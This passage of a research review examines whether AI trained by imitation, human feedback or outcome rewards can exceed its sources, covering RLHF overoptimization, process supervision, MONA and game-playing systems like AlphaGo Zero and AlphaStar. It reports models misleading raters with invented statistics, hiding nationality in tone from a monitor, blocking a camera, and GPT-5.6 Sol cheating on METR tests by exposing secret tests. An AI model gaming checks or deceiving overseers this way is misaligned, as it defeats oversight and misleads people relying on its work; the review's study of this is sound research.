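If α is 1, an expert who is 90 per cent accurate in one area and 5 per cent accurate in another writes down 90 per cent of the facts that come up in the first area and 5 per cent of those in the second. If α is 0.8, the expert writes down 92 and 24 per cent, so more of the expert's errors get into the text. Model accuracy rose steadily with α. With enough experts, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew just 1 per cent of the graph.

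Abreu and colleagues also prove, for the case of two experts, that selection can work only if the expert who is more accurate on a question tends to be the one who writes about it. The lawyer and the cryptographer meet this condition. The assumption is reasonable for technical subjects, where few outsiders write, but much less so for health or politics, where many people write confidently without knowing much.

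Generalization, which requires combining facts from different experts, was harder. Suppose one expert knows who wrote a book and another knows where that author was born. Only by combining the two facts can we tell where the book's author was born. The researchers trained a billion-parameter model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that some expert knew, then tested it on two-step questions whose halves came from different experts. The model had learned almost all the single facts, but it answered only 34 per cent of these questions correctly. Guessing based on which names often appear together would score 20 per cent.

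Rephrasing the single facts in several ways raised the score to 37 per cent, while rephrasing the two-step facts had no effect. Adding more two-step examples steadily improved the score, but each expert knew only a limited number of them. Having the model write out the intermediate step helped most, raising the score above 60 per cent. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into selection, since at least one expert knew each step. The result also supports Christiano's view that a model gets much of its ability from working through steps as people do.

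The result for two-step questions goes further than the chess result, because the model gave correct answers that nobody had written down. Each answer still followed from two facts that the experts already had between them, so the model went beyond the best expert but not beyond all of humanity. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover *skill discovery*, in which a model would acquire an ability that none of its sources had. Long chains of known facts can lead to real discoveries, especially in mathematics, but this model is far from making them, since it failed on nearly two thirds of two-step questions when it answered directly. The model was tiny by current standards, so its score is better evidence of why combining facts is difficult than of what the strongest systems can do.

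### Learning from a weaker teacher

Zhang and colleagues connect their work to what Burns and colleagues (2023) called weak-to-strong generalization, in which a large language model learns from a smaller or less trained one and ends up better than its teacher. In this setting the teacher is worse than the student from the start, unlike when a weaker model imitates ChatGPT.

Denoising can explain part of the effect. Suppose a weak model sorts film reviews into positive and negative and gets 80 per cent right, and a student is trained on its labels. If the weak model's errors are random, the student can't predict them, so its best guess for every review is the correct label, and it could come close to 100 per cent. But if the weak model always takes sarcastic reviews to be positive, a student that copies it perfectly will repeat those errors at any temperature.

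The student may still do better if it learned to recognise sarcasm in pretraining. It can then already distinguish good reviews from bad ones, and a few labels may be enough to show that the task requires this distinction. Copying the teacher's particular mistakes would take more training, but with enough training the student could learn those too, so stopping early may give the best result.

In that case the student's extra ability comes from its earlier training, and the weak labels mainly bring it out, as the word "eliciting" in the title of Burns and colleagues' paper suggests. So when a student outperforms its teacher, researchers can't conclude that imitation created a new ability unless they also know what the student could do before it saw the teacher's labels.

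## Whether learning from human approval stops at what people can judge

In RLHF, people judge answers instead of writing them. If this method has a limit, it depends on what people can recognise and on how well training captures their judgement.

### From comparisons to a score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3-style models to summarise Reddit posts. They started with a model fine-tuned on summaries written by the people who posted, then applied RLHF using people's choices between two summaries of the same post. The published dataset contains about 65,000 of these comparisons. The reward model gave each new summary one overall score.

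The predicted probability that a rater prefers one summary to another depends only on the difference between their scores, as in the physiotherapists' example. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A summary that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and one that leads by three points has a 95 per cent chance. The reward model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice, so the model learns by prediction, much as a base model does.

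During reinforcement learning, the language model's reward also includes a penalty:

reward = r − β × log(P_new(summary) / P_start(summary))

Here r is the reward model's score, P_start is the probability of the summary under the starting model, and P_new is its probability under the model in training. β sets the strength of the penalty, which grows as the model drifts from its starting point. The penalty keeps the summaries varied and similar to those the reward model has learned to score.

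Suppose the starting model writes a clear summary 10 per cent of the time and a dull one 90 per cent of the time, and the clear one scores one point more. The average reward is highest when each summary's probability is proportional to P_start × exp(r/β). With β at 1, the clear summary rises to 23 per cent, and with β at 0.2 it rises to 94 per cent. The penalty therefore discourages unusual answers without ruling them out. With β at 0.2, a summary that the starting model would write once in a million attempts must score about 2.8 points higher than the others to become as likely as all of them together, provided that it appears during training at all.

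### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the human-written summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. Raters still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model in about 65 per cent of comparisons after the researchers corrected for their greater length.

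These 2020 results contradict the simplest version of the limit, that a model can't do better than the people who wrote its examples. The standard to beat was low, though, since Reddit users probably don't put much work into summarising their own posts. Stiennon and colleagues also couldn't collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from asking for judgements and how much from better data. They expected reward models to be most useful for tasks where a good demonstration takes great skill or a lot of time, but summarising a short post takes neither.

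### Random errors and shared errors

Silver and Sutton object that raters can't reward a strategy whose value they don't see. This also applies to people who judge better than they write, and how much it matters depends on the kind of judging mistakes they make.

Suppose a rater's impression of an answer is its true quality plus a random error, and that the two vary equally from one answer to the next. If the rater picks the answer that seems best out of 100, it will on average seem about 3.5 standard deviations of true quality better than a typical answer. Half of that lead, about 1.8 standard deviations, is a real difference in quality, and the other half is the rater's error. Choosing from more answers increases both the real difference and the error.

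Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a more general version of this. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, and the error in judging it does too or stays within narrow bounds, then answers that seem better are always better on average. Raters who make only random errors of this kind slow a model's progress but don't limit how good it can become.

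A shared error can set one, as it did when most of the physiotherapists preferred the worse exercise plan.

### When a model learns to exploit the reward model

The reward model adds mistakes of its own, since it is trained on only a limited number of comparisons. To measure the effect without paying for human ratings, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the raters and called it the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold standard.

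Both scores rose at first. Later the smaller reward model's score kept rising while the gold-standard score fell, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimization. In the simplest form of optimization, best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The gold-standard score then followed the formula

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the starting model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, which for best-of-n equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 for a and 0.25 for b, the score peaks at around 100 answers:

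| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold-standard score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, d × (a − b × log d) fitted better. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold-standard scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The penalty for drifting didn't improve the best score. It had the same effect as stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

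The same pattern appeared with human raters in the Reddit experiments. Light optimization improved the summaries, but under much stronger optimization, people eventually tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower. Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences are used to judge quality.

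The gold standard is right by definition in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so the fall in scores comes entirely from the reward model's failure to match it. Developers can reduce that mismatch by asking people to compare the language model's new answers and retraining the reward model. Overoptimization therefore limits what a model can gain from one set of comparisons, which is a weaker limit than the one Silver and Sutton describe.

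More comparisons help, but very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the average gain in quality from M comparisons can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among the possible answers, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is large and p is 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ and a million allow 5.4σ. So a thousand times as much work by the raters raises the limit by only 38 per cent.

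This bound holds even if the raters never make a mistake. The proof assumes that judging two answers reveals nothing about the quality of a third, whereas a real reward model generalises from one answer to another. But Aouad and colleagues found similarly slow growth when they trained real reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter judge. On this evidence, learning from comparisons has no fixed limit, but each further gain requires far more comparisons than the one before.

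### When the raters are wrong

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF also makes people worse at judging. They used two kinds of task with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run the program and write their own tests.

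The models had about 7 billion parameters and had already learned from demonstrations. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, the evaluators had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

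| Task and reward | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF | All judgements that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Evaluators approved of the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after RLHF, but the answers were hardly more accurate. In one version of the reading task, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs the models wrote after RLHF.

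The models had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented statistics that sounded authoritative, and their arguments contradicted themselves less often. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests, and some faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. The reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, was therefore probably the cause.

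Three to five people without a time limit had settled the correct answers to the reading questions, so the study doesn't show that the answers were beyond human judgement. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and someone who reads 250 words a minute would get through only about a fifth of one in three minutes. The limit is therefore on what people can judge quickly, and developers could raise it by paying for more time, having a second model point out flaws, or writing down criteria for a model to apply. But these all cost more than the quick comparisons that make up much human feedback. The programming result is also evidence about automatic checks, because the reward there depended on two easy tests that a faulty program could pass.

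### Scoring each step

Another way to make judging easier is to divide the work into steps. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines outcome supervision as showing the learner every step of an attempt but scoring only the result. Process supervision also labels each step as valid or invalid, and partial supervision gives such a label only every few steps. Someone who couldn't find a thirty-line proof may still be able to check each line, so process supervision might take a model further than judging the whole attempt at once.

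*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on school mathematics with a 70-billion-parameter model. The process-based methods included imitating worked solutions and learning from people's labels for each step. Both kinds of feedback led to about equally accurate final answers. Without reward models, the model got 23.5 per cent of problems wrong when trained on final answers and 22.3 per cent wrong when trained to imitate human solutions.

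The models' reasoning differed more. The best model that learned only from final answers and five worked examples in its prompt made a mistake in its working on 12.4 per cent of the problems it answered correctly. For the best model trained with reinforcement learning on step labels, the figure was 3.8 per cent. These figures are rough, because the raters often disagreed. If a mistake counts only when both raters saw it, the 12.4 per cent falls to 2.1, and if one rater is enough, it rises to 22.8.

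Uesato and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that a reward model trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right agreed more closely with people's labels for the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Reinforcement learning against that reward model cut the rate of faulty working to 5.5 per cent. The researchers caution that the reward model's agreement with the step labels may be peculiar to simple problems, but it means that a model can sometimes learn from outcomes to recognise good steps without anyone labelling them.

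*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clear advantage for process supervision on harder problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4, and a reward model learned to predict the labels. The model scores a solution by the probability that every step is correct, calculated by multiplying the probabilities for each step. Ten steps at 0.99 each give a score of 0.90, but one step at 0.3 lowers it to 0.27.

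When this reward model chose among many solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2 per cent of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, which GPT-4 can't have seen in training, it scored 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote. The step-based reward model's advantage grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

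The two large reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on the same solutions. Training on step labels again worked better, but these labels came from the large step-based reward model, not people. The study used reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The results are therefore good evidence that checking steps helps to pick out correct solutions, but much weaker evidence that it would teach a model to write better ones.

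DeepSeek looked into using step scores for training but gave up on them. Its 2025 report on R1, a model that learned to reason mainly through rewards for correct answers, gives three reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to decide whether a step is right, because automatic labels are unreliable and people can't label enough steps. Finally, the model may learn to exploit a learned scorer's mistakes, so developers have to keep retraining the scorer. DeepSeek still considered step scores useful for ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues used them.

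### Approving a step before seeing where it leads

Both kinds of supervision can go wrong when an early step affects how a later one is scored. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If the reward for the program depends on passing those tests, ordinary reinforcement learning favours tests that are easy to pass. An overseer might approve each test because it is correct, without noticing that together the tests check very little.

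MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The difference from ordinary reinforcement learning lies in what counts towards the score of a step:

ordinary RL: reward for this step + all the rewards expected later

MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's estimate of how much it will help later

A step under MONA gets no credit for rewards that come afterwards, so training has no reason to favour a step that sets up a trick. The model can still learn to plan, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small settings designed to tempt the model into such tricks:

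| Task | What ordinary RL led to | What MONA led to |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program that passes them | Very simple tests, and programs that failed better ones | Programs that did better on tests the model hadn't seen |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it | A rewrite whose tone hinted at nationality | Decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
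| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes | Pushing in one box |

In the artificial loan data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow matched that decision only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of it. In one example, the model described the same finances more critically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's decisions got much worse, while decisions under MONA hardly changed.

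A mistake in one run suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide information. The researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the model still hid nationality in the tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

MONA stops working if the approval depends on results. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and used the copy's success as the approval for the rewrite. The hints about nationality came back because they helped the copy too. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that just lists the expected outputs for the tests.

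MONA deliberately relies on what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement, so it accepts part of the limit they want to remove. Farquhar and colleagues say that a model trained this way could still surpass human ability, and by more than imitation would allow. This is plausible, since an overseer can recognise a good step that nobody would have thought of demonstrating. The approval can also come from a much slower and more careful process than a quick judgement, such as a prediction market or a whole research project.

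But MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand along with the bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues think it would make it difficult or impossible to learn moves like move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a mistake. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward may be wrong, a baffling move that scores well could be a discovery or could exploit a flaw in the reward, and people may not be able to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider closer monitoring enough.

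### What a correct answer leaves unchecked

Outcome rewards don't depend on what a rater can judge, but they also don't measure how the model reached its answer. Many reasoning models write out their working before they answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether this working produced the answer on 40 kinds of puzzle, mainly with a 3-billion-parameter model.

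They tested whether the model used its reasoning and whether that reasoning was clear, both before and after reinforcement learning. For the first test, they cut the reasoning off at different points and made the model answer at once. If the probability of its answer hardly changed, the reasoning had contributed little. For the second, they removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. If the reasoning was complete, GPT-4o-mini should give the same answer both times.

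Training improved accuracy, but the first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17. At the end of training, the reasoning made almost no difference to the answer on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had risen by more than 50 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model didn't need to reason on many of these tasks. They trained it again to answer immediately, and it did about as well as before on the tasks where both measures had ended low. So the reward for correct answers had worked, but the written reasoning had largely not contributed to those answers. This matters most to someone who reads the reasoning to check the answer, as a rater under process supervision does.

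They found two remedies. The first was to fine-tune the model on a few worked explanations from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. On eight of the tasks, 64 explanations were enough to raise both measures substantially, and more explanations also raised the final accuracy. This supports Patel's view that imitation can prepare a model to learn from results. The second remedy was to add either measure to the reward, which improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy. All the models in the study had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently, especially on problems they can't solve without working through them.

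An answer can also pass a check without doing what the developer wanted, as happened with the two-test reward in Wen and colleagues' study. Any attempt that passes earns the full reward, even if it didn't solve the problem. Stronger models are better at solving problems, but they may also be better at passing the check without solving them.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the contents of the secret tests. On another,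 it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same basic set-up.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
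| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range that its tasks can measure reliably, and leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR believed, based on other test results, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

These were tests of a finished model, so they don't show that outcome rewards taught it to cheat. METR notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats. But a training program that used the same checks would have rewarded every cheat it failed to detect. Although a program could run the tests, people at METR had to decide which successes were legitimate. Those decisions account for the entire difference between the lowest estimate and the highest, which is more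 than twenty times as large.

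## What happened when game and proof systems stopped copying people

In board games, researchers can directly compare copying people with learning from results by training similar networks both ways and having them play each other. The best-known comparison comes from Go, where two players place stones to surround territory.

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's first Go program, learned from both human games and the outcomes of its own games. Silver et al. (2016) trained a network on 30 million positions from games people had played online on the KGS Go Server, and it predicted the expert's move in 57 per cent of new positions. They then improved this network through reinforcement learning in games against itself, and trained a second network to predict the winner of such games. During play, AlphaGo used both networks to search ahead. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a larger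 version beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Learning from human games had not limited AlphaGo to human-level play, but nobody knew whether it would have been stronger or weaker without them.

### How a search can teach a network

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed human games from the training. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, starts with random parameters and the rules of Go. Its single network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value v, between −1 and +1, that estimates who will win.

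Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which are imagined continuations of the game. At each position in a simulation, it follows the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √(simulations from this position) / (1 + simulations through this move)

Here Q is the average value of the positions that the move has led to so far, P is the probability the network gave the move, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for moves that have a high P and that the search has rarely tried.

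As an invented example, suppose c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations. It has followed move A 80 times, with P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1, and move B 10 times, with P at 0.1 and Q at 0.3. A scores 0.1 + 0.06 and B scores 0.3 + 0.09, so the next simulation follows B. If B keeps leading to good positions, it might end up with 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations. The search would then give B a probability of 75 per cent, up from the network's 10 per cent.

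That search result becomes the training target. After the game, the program knows the winner, z, which is +1 or −1, and adjusts the network to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π × log P

where π is the search's probability for each move. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large parameters.) The second term is the loss that language models use, with the search's choice in place of a person's. So AlphaGo Zero also learns by imitation, but it imitates the same network with time to think ahead. A better network then makes the search stronger, which provides better moves to imitate. The first term keeps this cycle tied to the rules, because it trains the network's values on who actually won.

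The program generated games with a new version of the network only after that version had won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the best version so far, so that it would not learn from a worse player. It also added random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that it sometimes tried moves that the network had rated as unlikely.

AlphaGo Zero trained for about three days on 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 in a match. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

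| Program | Human games in training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, at the start | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master is the best test of Patel's view that human data can be a starting point. It used nearly the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but began by learning human moves, and it beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games. Learning from people first therefore didn't stop it from becoming far better than they were. AlphaGo Zero still beat it 89–11. Master may have been weaker because it began with human moves, but it also used hand-designed board features, so the result doesn't show why it lost.

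The last row shows how well the network played on its own, without search. Its rating was more than 2,000 points lower than the full program's and slightly below AlphaGo Fan's.

AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including standard sequences of moves in the corners, and later favored some sequences that professionals didn't know. But it learned in a different order from people, and only late in training did it learn about "ladders", long chains of forced captures that beginners are soon taught.

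*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied a general version of the Go method, called AlphaZero, to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero played a chess match against the program Stockfish without losing a game, and won 90 of 100 shogi games against Elmo, a leading program. Stockfish examined 70 million chess positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero's advantage came from choosing better positions to examine.

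### Better at predicting experts, worse at Go

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture on human games from the KGS server. It predicted 60.4 per cent of the moves in new games from the server, better than earlier published systems. It also predicted professionals' moves and the winners of their games better than the self-play network did. But when each network guided a search with 0.4 seconds per move, the self-play player was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of training, and it ended up much stronger.

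This is possible because prediction accuracy counts every departure from the expert's move as an error, even when the new move is better. The search let the human-trained player look ahead and reject some of the moves its network suggested, but it didn't remove the disadvantage.

The comparison is good evidence that learning to predict experts is the wrong objective for a program that should play as well as possible. It is weaker evidence about human data itself, because the two networks differed in more than the source of their moves. The self-play network had a constant supply of new games, while the human-trained network had a fixed collection. Each human position supplied only the move the person chose, whereas a search can divide its probability among several good moves. The researchers also gave the human-trained network's value estimate only a hundredth of its usual weight in training,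 to stop it from memorising the results of particular games.

### Copying a move or predicting its value

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, took only the positions from 10 million human games and labeled them with Stockfish, a chess engine that plays much better than people. The study therefore compares two ways of learning from the same engine.

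The researchers trained each network to predict one of three things: the move Stockfish ranked best, Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning from a position, or its estimate of that chance after each legal move. The networks that predicted chances of winning chose a move by evaluating every legal option and taking the best.

Each position has about 30 legal moves, so labelling every move produces about 30 times as much data. Ruoss and colleagues therefore reran the comparison with 40 million examples for each network. All the networks had 9 million parameters.

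| What the network learned to predict | Puzzles solved, same games | Rating lead over copying, same games | Rating lead over copying, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 492 | 252 |
| Value of the position | 77.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Stockfish's best move | 65.7% | – | – |

The extra data explained why predicting the value of each move had done better than predicting the value of the position, but not why both did better than copying. A lead of about 260 Elo points over the copying network means scoring roughly 82 per cent against it.

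Ruoss and colleagues think the main reason is that the best move alone leaves out much of the information in Stockfish's evaluations. In an invented position, one move might give a 62 per cent chance of winning, another 61 and a third 5. When a network is trained to copy the best move, only the first counts as right, so the loss treats the second as no better than the third. Training on values also teaches the network that the second move is nearly as good as the first and the third is far worse. The researchers suspect that training on Stockfish's full ranking of the moves would close most of the gap, but they didn't test this.

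Some of the gap may instead come from how the networks choose moves. The copying network runs once per move, while the others run about 30 times, once for each legal move. The same study found a similar gap in AlphaZero, whose network learned its move probabilities from a search. Without search, AlphaZero's rating was 1,777 when it played the most probable move and 1,992 when it compared the values of all the moves. So better training targets alone probably wouldn't close the whole gap.

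The largest network, with 270 million parameters, was rated 2,299 in a tournament between programs, below the 2,711 of the Stockfish version that labelled its data. The small chess models, by contrast, had surpassed the weak players they copied. Ruoss and colleagues write that a network trained this way is unlikely to do much better than its teacher. That limit can still be high by human standards, since this network was rated 2,895 against people on Lichess. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) calls such play "master" rather than "grandmaster" level because the rating depends so much on the opponents. For instance, people often resign in lost positions, while programs play on and exploit a late mistake.

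Human knowledge in a system's history doesn't necessarily hold it back either. According to Ruoss and colleagues, Stockfish 16's evaluation network learned from an earlier Stockfish that used human rules of thumb. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a computer chess rating list from April 2026 in which Stockfish is rated 3,652 and Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, is rated 3,444.

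### StarCraft, where self-play alone failed

StarCraft II is a computer game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, each chosen from roughly 10²⁶ possibilities. Players can't see everything their opponents do. DeepMind's 2019 program, AlphaStar, doesn't use a search like AlphaGo Zero's to choose its actions.

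In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. Imitation, including some extra training on games won by the strongest players, put it above 84 per cent of ranked players. Reinforcement learning then raised it above 99.8 per cent.

To measure how much the human games mattered, the researchers repeated the training on a smaller scale, with one map and one of the game's three races. On their rating scale, a program that does nothing scores 0, and the game's own "Very Easy" opponent scores 418.

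| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None, RL only | 149 |
| Imitation only, no RL | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

Without human games, the StarCraft program was worse than the easiest built-in opponent. A lack of early wins can't be the whole reason, because self-play supplies them in StarCraft too. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a player that has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft could be better, but building them takes a long series of correct decisions, and using them badly is worse than not having them. A program that tries small changes at random will keep returning to ground units.

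Human games helped most as a starting point, raising the result of RL from 149 to 1,020 points. But they also helped during RL, which complicates the idea that human data is only a starting point. Without further use of human games, RL gained just 84 points over imitation alone. The penalty, which works like the one in RLHF and keeps the program trying the range of strategies that people use, added another 380 points, and the rewards for following human strategies added 140. So most of RL's gain over imitation depended on continuing to use human games during RL.

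Copying human players didn't limit AlphaStar to their level, but it didn't become clearly superhuman either. Its best rating on the public ladder was 6,275, slightly below the 6,334 that the researchers calculated for Dario Wünsch, a professional player who advised them. The researchers had also limited AlphaStar's speed and its view of the map to make the games fair, so the method might have achieved a higher rating without those limits.

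### Diplomacy, where the other players are people

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe, and none can get far without help from others. Researchers often study the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

In a two-player game that one side must lose, a perfect strategy can't lose on average to anyone, so it doesn't matter whether the learner practised against people. In a cooperative game, though, the best move depends on what the other players expect. Programs that learned to drive only among copies of themselves might all settle on the left side of the road, which would work among themselves but not among people who drive on the right.

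*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) found signs of this problem. The researchers trained an agent through self-play and tested it against models that imitate people. The agent generally did better against them when the researchers stopped training early or used a fixed model of human play to suggest moves during training. But it also did better when it chose moves with its own trained policy than with the human model, so self-play had taught it something useful.

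*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplodocus, an agent that optimizes for reward while staying close to a policy that imitates people. During self-play, it also improves its model of how people play. Two versions played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, who ranged from beginners to experts. Both versions had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third in a separate rating.

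Human games served a different purpose here than in StarCraft. They taught the agent about the other players, who are part of its environment. In principle, an agent could learn this from the results of games against people instead of copies of itself, but it would need far more games than people are willing to play.

### AlphaProof

In mathematics, a proof checker can verify whether an attempt succeeded, so a system can learn from outcomes without an opponent. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which uses the proof checker Lean. AlphaProof searches for a proof step by step, much as AlphaZero searches for a move, and learns from the proofs that Lean accepts.

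AlphaProof began with about 100,000 human proofs, which helped it get its first successes, because a random series of steps almost never proves anything interesting. It also needed many problems to practise on, so a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into about 80 million Lean statements, according to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper. By Silver and Sutton's figures, AlphaProof then generated about a thousand proofs for every human one.

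People supplied the original problems, but not the proofs that AlphaProof had to find. Even a bad translation of a problem into Lean can be useful, since it is still an exact statement and Lean can check any proof of it. The large range of problems also partly replaces an improving opponent. As AlphaProof gets better, it can prove statements that used to be too hard for it and learn from them.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth. Google DeepMind's *Breakthrough models AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve advanced reasoning problems in mathematics* (2024) announced the joint result, equivalent to a silver medal. Contestants have nine hours in total, but Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal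 at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that their result took several days of computation.

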